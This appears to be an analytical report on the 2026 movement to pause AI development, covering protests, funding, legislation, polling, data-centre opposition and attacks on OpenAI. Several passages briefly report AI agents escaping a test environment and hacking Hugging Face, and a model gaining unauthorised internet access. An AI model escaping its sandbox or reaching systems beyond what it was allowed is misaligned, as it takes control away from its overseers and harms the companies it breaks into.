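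PauseAI's British branch marched again on 21 November, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA* reports about 1,000 marchers, most of them young, though the figure may be PauseAI's own. Two weeks later, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion held their March Against the Machines along the same route. Mills (2026) reports in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* that it drew "hundreds".

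PauseAI's British branch has claimed that its protests double in size about every seven months. They grew faster between February and November, more than tripling in under nine months, or doubling every five months. The branch imagines a march of a million people forcing a prime minister to open treaty talks. Even at the faster pace, a march that size would be ten doublings and more than four years away. The organisers do not expect to get there by steady growth. In their scenario, a serious AI disaster suddenly makes millions of people in Britain aware of the danger, and the branch immediately calls the march.

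The American crowds have been smaller and more scattered. On 20 October Irreplaceable held what it billed as a national walkout in 50 cities and campuses. KQED counted about two dozen people at the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reports "dozens" at the State University of New York at Purchase. In Boston, organisers expected students from seven universities, including Harvard and MIT. If each of the 50 sites drew two dozen people, the total was about 1,200. Some sites must have drawn more, but even five times that total would be 6,000. In 1981 the first national teach-ins on nuclear war reached 150 campuses and, by the organisers' count, more than 100,000 people.

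### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence. The same day Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that tests whether the company's safety methods work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade.

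Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out two days later, in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, that the warning was hardly new. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a public statement that AI could cause human extinction, and news coverage moved on. This time people had already read about AI agents breaking into real companies' computers, so losing control of AI no longer sounded like science fiction. Coxon had also given up his job, and a colleague who stayed behind agreed with him in public. Within a week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improving AI models.

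Foot reports that "tens of thousands" of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days. He gives no source for the number, which probably came from the campaign. For comparison, about 200 people a month had been applying to volunteer with PauseAI worldwide, although volunteering takes more commitment than signing up. Miller said that "suddenly the message clicks". On 15 September campaigners gathered outside Downing Street to ask for stronger safeguards. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the protest directly to Hubinger's figure.

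The estimate's time frame changed as it spread. Foot's article gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction "by the end of the decade", which would mean 2030, but Hubinger had said within ten years, or by 2036. A campaign that relies on a scientist's estimate has a strong interest in correcting this kind of mistake, because otherwise critics will do so once 2030 has passed.

PauseAI had been preparing for such a moment. Its leaders borrow an idea from the American writers Mark and Paul Engler, who call a sudden rush of mass participation a "moment of the whirlwind". Such a moment helps only a movement that already has the people and systems to use it. Paul Engler also co-founded Momentum, the programme that trained Sunrise's founders. Earlier in 2026 PauseAI had set up a system to alert volunteers to big news, and had used it once, when Anthropic released a model with a new level of hacking skill.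 After Coxon resigned, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer, told supporters to "do nothing but contact journalists and policymakers" for the next few days.

Signing up was easy, and most people did nothing more. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most one in twenty of those who signed up joined the November march. Many would have lived far from London, and some may have written to their MPs instead. The hacking stories and the resignation came so close together that nobody can tell how many people would have signed up because of either one alone.

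### Climate organisers, unions, churches and company insiders

Experienced climate organisers have moved into several of the AI groups. Jon Warnow, who co-founded 350.org and helped organise the People's Climate March, took over from Gates as director of Humans in Control in August 2026. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion, set up Pull the Plug with Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists Sunrise and Food & Water Watch among its partners, and Irreplaceable later added the Campus Climate Network. These organisers know how to run a national day of action, and they have their own reason to take part, because data centres use large amounts of electricity and water. At the rally outside OpenAI, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

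Unions are the allies with the most members. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) describes how leaders of many of the largest American unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 to denounce "AI oligarchs". But they called for an equitable introduction of AI with workers in charge, which a company could offer without slowing its research. National Nurses United, however, signed up as a partner in the walkout for a freeze. Most unions will be tested if an employer offers job guarantees in exchange for dropping their other demands, because members pay them to protect jobs.

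*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, calls for people to stay in charge of AI and has an unusually broad list of supporters. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Progressive Democrats of America endorsed it, and so did PauseAI, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. This kind of coalition would fit Jeffrey Heninger's advice, drawn from the history of environmentalism, to find allies in both parties before an issue divides them.

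The walkout's partners were much more uniformly progressive. They included the Women's March and Voters of Tomorrow. Irreplaceable takes donations through ActBlue, a platform for Democratic and progressive causes. Humans in Control, another partner, calls itself cross-partisan and plans to question candidates of both parties. PauseAI tries to stay neutral by talking only about AI. Staying neutral is harder in Washington than in London, because Republican voters can see which other groups are marching.

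AI safety campaigners have allies inside the companies they oppose, which most earlier movements lacked. Irreplaceable's website quotes these insiders extensively, including Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI who wrote that "ai might kill everyone and we need to slow down". It also quotes the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic on the dangers of their own products. Warnings from insiders are hard to dismiss as ignorance, but some sceptics call them marketing, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful and worth buying. Miller told Foot that he understood the suspicion and wished the danger were a hoax.

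Support from company heads is worth less than support from their employees, because it can be conditional. PauseAI's February march asked the heads of the leading companies to back a pause publicly, and noted that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said he would support one in principle. An executive can safely say this while his rivals have not agreed to stop. Such support carries the danger of co-optation that Gamson described. To guard against it, Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from founders or senior executives.

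### Marches, hunger strikes and a sit-in

Most of the work is lawful and fairly routine. PauseAI US invited volunteers to Washington for four days in April 2026 to learn lobbying and meet their representatives. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of one of PauseAI's conferences that year, praises organisers who ran stalls at festivals and kept following up with the same politicians' offices. PauseAI's British branch got more than 60 politicians to sign a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The German branch collected signatures from 152 professors, and the French branch asked local election candidates for pledges.

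PauseAI's leaders explain this work by describing a conference they held at the European Parliament in February 2026. Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian member, agreed with them but said she needed more public support before she could act. They conclude that politicians have heard enough briefings and now need to hear from voters. A politician who asks for more public support may be politely refusing, but a legislative aide gave much the same advice to the students who lobbied Congress about nuclear tests in 1962.

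Stop AI has used more disruptive methods. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices in 2024 and 2025, and police arrested several of them. They hoped to use the criminal case to put the company's conduct on trial by arguing that they had broken the law to prevent a greater harm. In November 2025, an investigator from the city's public defender's office, which represented them, walked up to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during a live talk and handed him a subpoena to testify. The subpoena got far more coverage than the blockades had.

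In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco that lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker, began another outside Google DeepMind in London a few days later. Trazzi asked only that Hassabis promise to stop releasing more powerful models if the other leading companies did the same. A hunger strike needs only one or two people, which suits a movement with few members, but it puts pressure on a company only if the public is watching and cares about the striker.

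On 10 August 2026 more than 30 students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's new Washington office, a few blocks from the White House, after a training session run by Sunrise, the Young Democratic Socialists of America and QuitGPT. Police arrested 13 of them two hours later, by Sunrise's count in Common Dreams (2026). The students' banner read "Stop Stealing Our Future". Raya Gupta, one of the organisers, talked about jobs after college, clean drinking water and technology companies buying elections, but did not mention extinction. The sit-in was part of a campaign for politicians to "Dump Big Tech", which resembles Sunrise's 2018 demand that Democrats refuse fossil fuel money.

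PauseAI keeps its protests legal. Its leaders think that violent or illegal factions that attach themselves to the group could destroy its legitimacy, and they have promised to publicly disown any group that advocates violence. Stop AI's founders wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI rules out. Pull The Plug describes itself as non-violent, which is a looser commitment than staying within the law, since Extinction Rebellion was also non-violent when it planned for mass arrests.

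The hardest boundary to maintain has been the one between PauseAI and PauseAI US. The international group licenses its name to its branches and can withdraw the licence, but PauseAI US is independent and uses the same name anyway. Most people who see the name on a placard will not know that there are two organisations. PauseAI announced in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* that it no longer endorsed the American group. The online argument that followed was partly about how harshly campaigners should judge the people who build AI, and whether the public should see them as reckless.

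### What they borrow from earlier movements

Irreplaceable presents its walkout as a sequel to the Nuclear Freeze rally in Central Park on 12 June 1982. Its website says that experts had called a nuclear freeze naive, but that after the rally "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". This reduces five years of disputed history to one sentence and leaves out that the United States never adopted a freeze. The photograph of marchers with freeze banners is from 2022, according to its caption. The website also says that "they walked out in 1982", but the rally was on a Saturday, when most of the crowd had no work or school to leave.

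The walkout itself is closer to the climate school strikes. It suits students, who lose little by missing a class, and reporters, because an empty classroom is easy to explain. It suits workers much less, since they can be fired for leaving work for an afternoon. Greta Thunberg also benefited from repeating her strikes every Friday.

Irreplaceable adopted the word "freeze" without the mutual, verifiable terms that made the nuclear Freeze popular. Randall Forsberg's proposal won over Republican towns because it required the Soviet Union to stop too and to let others check. According to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026), the October demonstrators wanted a "national freeze", which raises the question of what China would do. PauseAI and Humans in Control do not use the word, but they have kept Forsberg's idea of a mutual and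 verifiable halt, which is a more useful lesson from the Freeze than its imagery.

The groups also borrow from earlier movements in less visible ways. PauseAI follows the American activist Bill Moyer in dividing a movement's work into four roles (citizen, reformer, rebel and organiser of change). Moyer developed his theory after meeting Seabrook's occupiers in 1978, less than a year after their great success, and finding that they believed they had failed. PauseAI sees itself as the organiser and leaves the rebel role to others. Pull the Plug took its citizens' assembly from Extinction Rebellion. On the February march Irina Tavera, PauseAI's organising director, compared the present with the arrival of nuclear weapons and said that countries "can choose coordination over competition". A marcher in November instead cited the international ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.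 That precedent is more encouraging because governments did ban CFCs, although manufacturers had substitutes to sell.

Miller thinks his demand is easier than the climate movement's. He told Foot that the campaign asks only that companies "not develop the next generation of AI" and does not ask people to stop using energy. He is right about the public, since nobody would have to give up a tool they already use. The burden would fall on a few very rich companies and on governments that want to stay ahead of one another, and he needs the consent of both.

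### Money and staff

PauseAI has run on less than $600,000 in total since 2023. Until late 2025, about twenty volunteers led it together, and whoever attended a meeting shaped its decisions. PauseAI then replaced them with a small paid team under Fournes, who had worked for the French branch without pay for two years. The British branch costs about £100,000 a year. PauseAI France, the first branch to support itself, has more than 100 paying members and its own staff. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising appeal looking ahead to 2026, PauseAI US projected a yearly budget of $440,000.

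Humans in Control stretches its money by having paid staff train volunteers who then recruit their own teams, a method that Barack Obama's 2008 campaign made famous. The group says it is too early to tell whether those teams will last without help from staff. Whether they last is a better measure of the group's health than the number of people who sign a form.

The industry has far more to spend than these groups. Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports AI development, was on course to spend $200 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to Common Dreams. Tech workers and unions launched the Guardrails Alliance in June with $5 million to oppose it (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a committee supporting President Trump, more than forty times what PauseAI had ever spent.

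Money matters less to a protest movement than to a political committee, but a movement still needs paid staff to answer the people who sign up. In the summer of 2026 PauseAI's leaders wrote that newcomers were already arriving faster than they could take them in, that they needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned, and that they expected to run out of money in October. Coxon resigned in September. On 25 November, Gates (2026) argued in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the groups were still badly underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety work and needed money within weeks. Gates founded one of these groups, and the organisations wrote most of the article's descriptions of themselves, so donors should check the claims of success. The shortage is easier to believe, since a group that expects to close in a month cannot hire anyone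 to phone tens of thousands of new supporters.

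## What AI activism has changed so far, and the case against a mass movement

No government has halted the development of advanced AI, which is what PauseAI set out to achieve. Campaigners can point to smaller changes, including a bill in Congress, two state laws, conditional promises from company heads and dozens of cancelled data centres. It is hard to say how much protest contributed, because the 2026 protests grew in the same months that AI agents broke into real companies' computers and employees of AI companies began to warn the public.

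### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently prohibit systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

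The bill combines Stop AI's permanent ban with much of PauseAI's pause. But *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cited hacking incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged, and the companies' past pledges to stop if their systems became unsafe. It did not mention protest. That is only weak evidence that protest had no influence, since a senator would rather cite dangerous AI systems than a small demonstration. Jacob Coxon's warning cannot have prompted the bill, because he resigned from Anthropic five days after the announcement. The largest march about AI by then, in London, had drawn between 300 and 500 people.

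Writers and scientists had reached Sanders earlier. In February he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at their research institute in Berkeley, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cited the 2023 open letter in which more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked for a six-month pause, and quoted the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic on slowing down. The idea of a pause therefore came to Sanders largely from experts and executives, and the summer's incidents gave him a reason to ask for more.

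A researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind were then among those who endorsed the bill by name, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill is still unlikely to become law. It must be reintroduced if it has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January, and President Trump can veto it. In September he told the UN that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

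On the day Sanders announced his ban, two other representatives, one from each party, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would produce voluntary guidelines for organisations that use AI agents, Common Dreams reported. Congress could pass something like this and treat the matter as settled. His proposed ban might instead make binding safety rules look moderate, but in the experiments on radical flanks, a radical goal did almost nothing to help more moderate groups.

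### Letters, state laws and company pauses

The politicians' letter to Google DeepMind would almost certainly not exist without PauseAI's British branch, which organised it. It is therefore the easiest effect to credit to activists, but it is also one of the least consequential because it is not binding.

The state safety laws have more force. California's, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. The laws' main sponsors were Scott Wiener and Alex Bores. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* called them "AI safety champions" when both announced runs for the House of Representatives. Encode officially sponsored the California bill, which was not certain to pass, since Newsom had vetoed a stronger one in 2024. But legislators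 and lobbyists achieved these gains before any large protest about AI.

Later pressure came from elsewhere. On 18 September 2026, ten days after Coxon resigned, Newsom signed an order to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies. Fortune described him as one of several possible presidential candidates rushing to show they took AI seriously.

Company heads had begun to talk about slowing down before that. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too. Four months earlier, a hunger striker outside his London office had asked him for nearly the same promise. The timing is consistent with the protest having influenced him, but Hassabis already knew about the danger, having signed a public warning about extinction in 2023. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026)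 reports that technology chief executives were urging the United Nations to act in the week that Sanders and Casar published their bill.

The one actual halt had a much clearer cause. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. PauseAI wants a treaty to replace pauses that companies begin and end by themselves.

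### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026, and several of their candidates had campaigned against data centres. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), a summary of an article by the technology journalist Casey Newton, describes two of them. Gina Hinojosa was elected governor of Texas after calling for an immediate moratorium on new data centres, and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio from a man he called "the face of data centers".

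Reporters disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democrats' victories. The Information, in *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, attributes them partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped shape key races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI does not seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. His view fits the size of the swing better, because Democrats also won in states where AI was not a main issue. Newton himself lists high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption as reasons voters punished Republicans.

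The industry's election spending is more tempting evidence. Cryptocurrency and AI companies spent $250 million, much of it through super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections. Their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). They had put $74.7 million into the losing side of those races and $28.3 million into the winning side. Most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

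But in a landslide against their party, Republicans in close races tend to lose no matter who pays for their advertisements. Showing that AI money hurt them would require comparing them with Republicans in similar seats who did not receive it. Still, the money did not save them, which may make other politicians less afraid of the industry.

Hashim expects a bill regulating the most advanced models to pass early in 2027 and thinks Trump might even sign it. Revell (2026) emphasises in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that the president keeps his veto. Groups that want a pause can claim little credit for this. Humans in Control, for instance, was less than a year old and preparing for 2028.

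### Data centres

Local opponents of data centres have stopped more building than every other campaign about AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* that they blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as many projects as in all of 2025, and that the number of local groups doubled to 833 in 49 states. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45 projects worth $68 billion for the second quarter.

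A narrower count covers only projects that were stopped. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports 16 in the third quarter, worth $64 billion, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16, zoning bans stopped four, and developers withdrew the other five. New York became the first state to impose a moratorium (Axios, *AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). Other governments have begun to restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one (Data Center Watch, *Briefing 09/24/2026*, 2026).

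Stopping a data centre project does not necessarily slow AI. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked more than 300 local moratoriums and found that most either did not cover a project's site, did not affect its permit or did not interfere with its timetable. Areas with moratoriums had about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres, but only three projects, with about 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late (Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). That is about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts SemiAnalysis expected to open in 2027, or roughly three weeks of building.

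That audit appeared in October and left out a state-level pause in Texas. After the election, in which more than 30 ballot measures against data centres passed, the bank Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 per cent of planned American expansion, Hashim reports. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a moratorium can cover a project without delaying it and because the audit came before the election, which put opponents of data centres into office. The effect in 2027 will probably be larger than SemiAnalysis estimated but much smaller than the 45 per cent figure suggests.

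Residents at these hearings were protecting their water, electricity bills and land, and few were asking for a pause on superintelligence. Newton notes that AI companies can move data centres to other states or countries. A delay could still help people who want more time for safety research, but local opponents did not choose their targets with that in mind. A town has no reason to care whether a data centre it blocks would have trained a new model or run an existing one.

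### What the polls measure

Americans dislike AI. In a spring 2026 NBC News poll reported by Transformer, AI had a worse balance of positive and negative views than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. According to a TechRadar headline, 59% of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their community. In December Transformer published a poll under the headline "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". The same series included Trahan (2026), *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, in which the Democratic congresswoman argued that her party could not wait until 2028 to act.

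In the Ada Lovelace Institute's latest survey, reported by Transformer in 2025, 72 per cent of people in Britain said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in 2023. But supporting a law in a survey takes no effort, and few politicians will take on a rich industry over an issue that few voters prioritise.

AI was a low public priority in 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey that June of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Students were more worried about their own prospects, and 60 per cent feared that they would struggle to find work. Ballot measures on data centres and the autumn's news have surely raised AI's ranking since. But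 the ballot measures show that people care about building sites near them, which may be a poor guide to what they think of superintelligence.

### Which warnings persuade people

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages for campaigners. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about the dangers of AI, four at a time, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction, did worst overall.

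They suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay more attention to dangers that resemble their own experience. They did not test these explanations. Their method only ranks messages against each other, so existential risk could have come last and still have persuaded many people. It came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, which is better than in most groups and relevant to a student movement.

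The ranking also doesn't measure what people would do next. The researchers hope that worry about jobs will make AI matter more to the public and lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. But someone who joins a campaign out of fear for their job may be satisfied with retraining or a pay guarantee. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely saw their own employment as a political issue.

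Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a larger experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned participants to read either nothing or a fictional politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, then asked whether they would sign one of three online petitions. They conclude that politicising AI reduces political engagement.

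That conclusion is too broad for campaigners to rely on. Among people who read nothing, 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic statement lowered willingness by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, but the pessimistic statement, the closest to what activists say, had no significant effect. It also raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, from 64 per cent. The warning did not backfire, but its failure to make more people willing to sign is a problem for a movement.

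The experiment took place in October and November 2024, long before the hacking incidents, and its statements were about the economy rather than extinction. The effects on policy views had disappeared by a follow-up about two months later. Only about 3 per cent of participants signed a petition, which means many who said they would sign did not.

The most recent test suggests that events persuade people better than authorities do. In late July 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script based its case for catastrophic risk on warnings from Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives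 did not.

For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the executives with the story of OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Conservatives who had dismissed the danger as speculation now found it plausible. Although the incident had happened weeks earlier, most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified.

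The groups were small and Engagious changed other parts of the script, so the result is suggestive at best. It also fits the idea that a trigger event needs campaigners to explain it. The six policies that both sides supported included safety tests, incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, but not a pause. Participants supported these policies even when they did not worry about catastrophe. A campaign for safety rules may therefore not need to convince people that AI could kill everyone, though a campaign to halt development probably does.

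### The case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, made the best-known argument against a popular movement in September 2025. He thinks AI safety has two strong assets, its experts' credibility and most people's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could ruin both. He worries that the movement could be captured, because a campaign that needs crowds will take up whatever issues draw them, such as data centres or child safety, until the resulting laws no longer address the danger of losing control of AI. He also worries that protest would expose reasonable organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters".

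Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, described a related problem to Transformer. He thought an alliance with the wider anti-AI movement would bring in passionate people who misunderstand the situation, and gave the dispute over how much water data centres use as an example. Campaigners who exaggerate one harm may find it harder to get people to listen to them about another.

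Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab replies that insiders underestimate the public's ability to understand complicated subjects, but she has more sympathy for the fear that AI will become a partisan issue. She says the climate movement's many groups worked together because they shared the goal of slowing global warming, and she is unsure whether people worried about copyright, jobs and extinction could agree on one goal. Felix De Simone, organising director of PauseAI US, said his group accepts people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solution. This policy keeps newcomers from changing the group's demand, but it gives an illustrator worried about copyright little reason to stay.

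The other reply is that working inside government has not achieved enough. Safety advocates there helped to win an executive order from President Biden, which Trump rescinded, and parts of the EU's AI Act, which the EU then moved to water down and delay. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that organised groups will decide what goes into its laws. If the AI safety community stays out of politics, McCoy said, "its concerns will be left out". John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains AI's dangers to the public, thinks campaigners must take "side roads" through jobs and children to reach the subject of extinction.

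Events since then partly support both sides. Capture has not removed extinction from the agenda, since Sanders came to the issue through his long fight with billionaires and still proposed a ban on superintelligence. But voters and local governments have passed limits on data centres instead. Leicht also has a point about credibility. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired Sherman and parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips emerged of him saying on a podcast that people ought to respond to the AI race by going to the companies' labs to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

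Leicht's argument depends on AI safety people being able to choose whether there will be a movement. By late 2026 they could not, because 833 local groups, several unions and the Sunrise Movement were already campaigning about AI for their own reasons. AI safety groups could still choose whether to join them, and those that joined would have some chance of influencing the demands.

### The threat to OpenAI and the attack on Altman's home

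In November 2025 OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. No attack on the offices took place, but Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

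Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building. Officers reportedly found a document in his backpack with the names and home addresses of AI executives. He had not stood trial when Goldman wrote five days later. Police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house within 48 hours of the first attack, then released them pending investigation. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

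Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said none of the messages explicitly called for violence and that he had never been a member. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and that he stopped posting when told it would.

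PauseAI condemned the attack unequivocally. Stop AI said its current leaders were committed to nonviolence and it had removed Kirchner in 2025. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, said she had earlier expelled both of Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law. The boundaries between groups had therefore worked as intended, but reporters still had to explain that the two groups were separate and that neither had planned an attack.

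Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and long-standing critic of these groups, argues that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against confusing people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology, and thinks ignoring their concerns feeds resentment. Transformer adds that decades of climate warnings have not led to attacks on oil executives on the scale one might expect.

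The climate comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate campaigners usually talk about harm over decades, while some AI researchers speak of everyone dying within ten years, and a shorter deadline leaves less time for lawful methods to work. Two episodes are too few to settle the question. They took up the groups' time and hurt their credibility, but five months later tens of thousands of people still signed up to PauseAI's British campaign, so any lasting damage was small compared with the effect of the autumn's news. Many commenters on social media cheered the attack on Altman's home, and a movement that grows quickly will recruit some people who share that view, though Wasow's findings on the 1960s suggest that voters generally would not share it.

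### Money, China and a harm people can see

Campaigns against older technologies had some advantages that AI campaigners lack. For example, a delay could end a reactor project that its owner could barely afford. AI companies, by contrast, want more data centres than they can build, so a developer who loses one site still has good reason to look for another. Analysts told Revell that spending would stay strong in 2027 despite the election.

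Governments also see AI as a contest. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Trump said in September, the week of a state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Casar told reporters that people in the technology industry and elsewhere had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. His bill directs the government to seek an agreement but would pause American development before reaching one. Randall Forsberg's Freeze, by contrast, asked both superpowers to stop together. Some of the conservative men in Engagious's focus groups worried that China would not restrain itself if America did, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. That makes a mutual halt easier to win support for than the national freeze that students demanded in October.

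The third difference is that AI safety campaigners have few victims to point to. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded because viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover. The Hugging Face incident gave people a first real example and changed minds in the focus groups, but a break-in at a software company is a much milder harm than radioactive milk.
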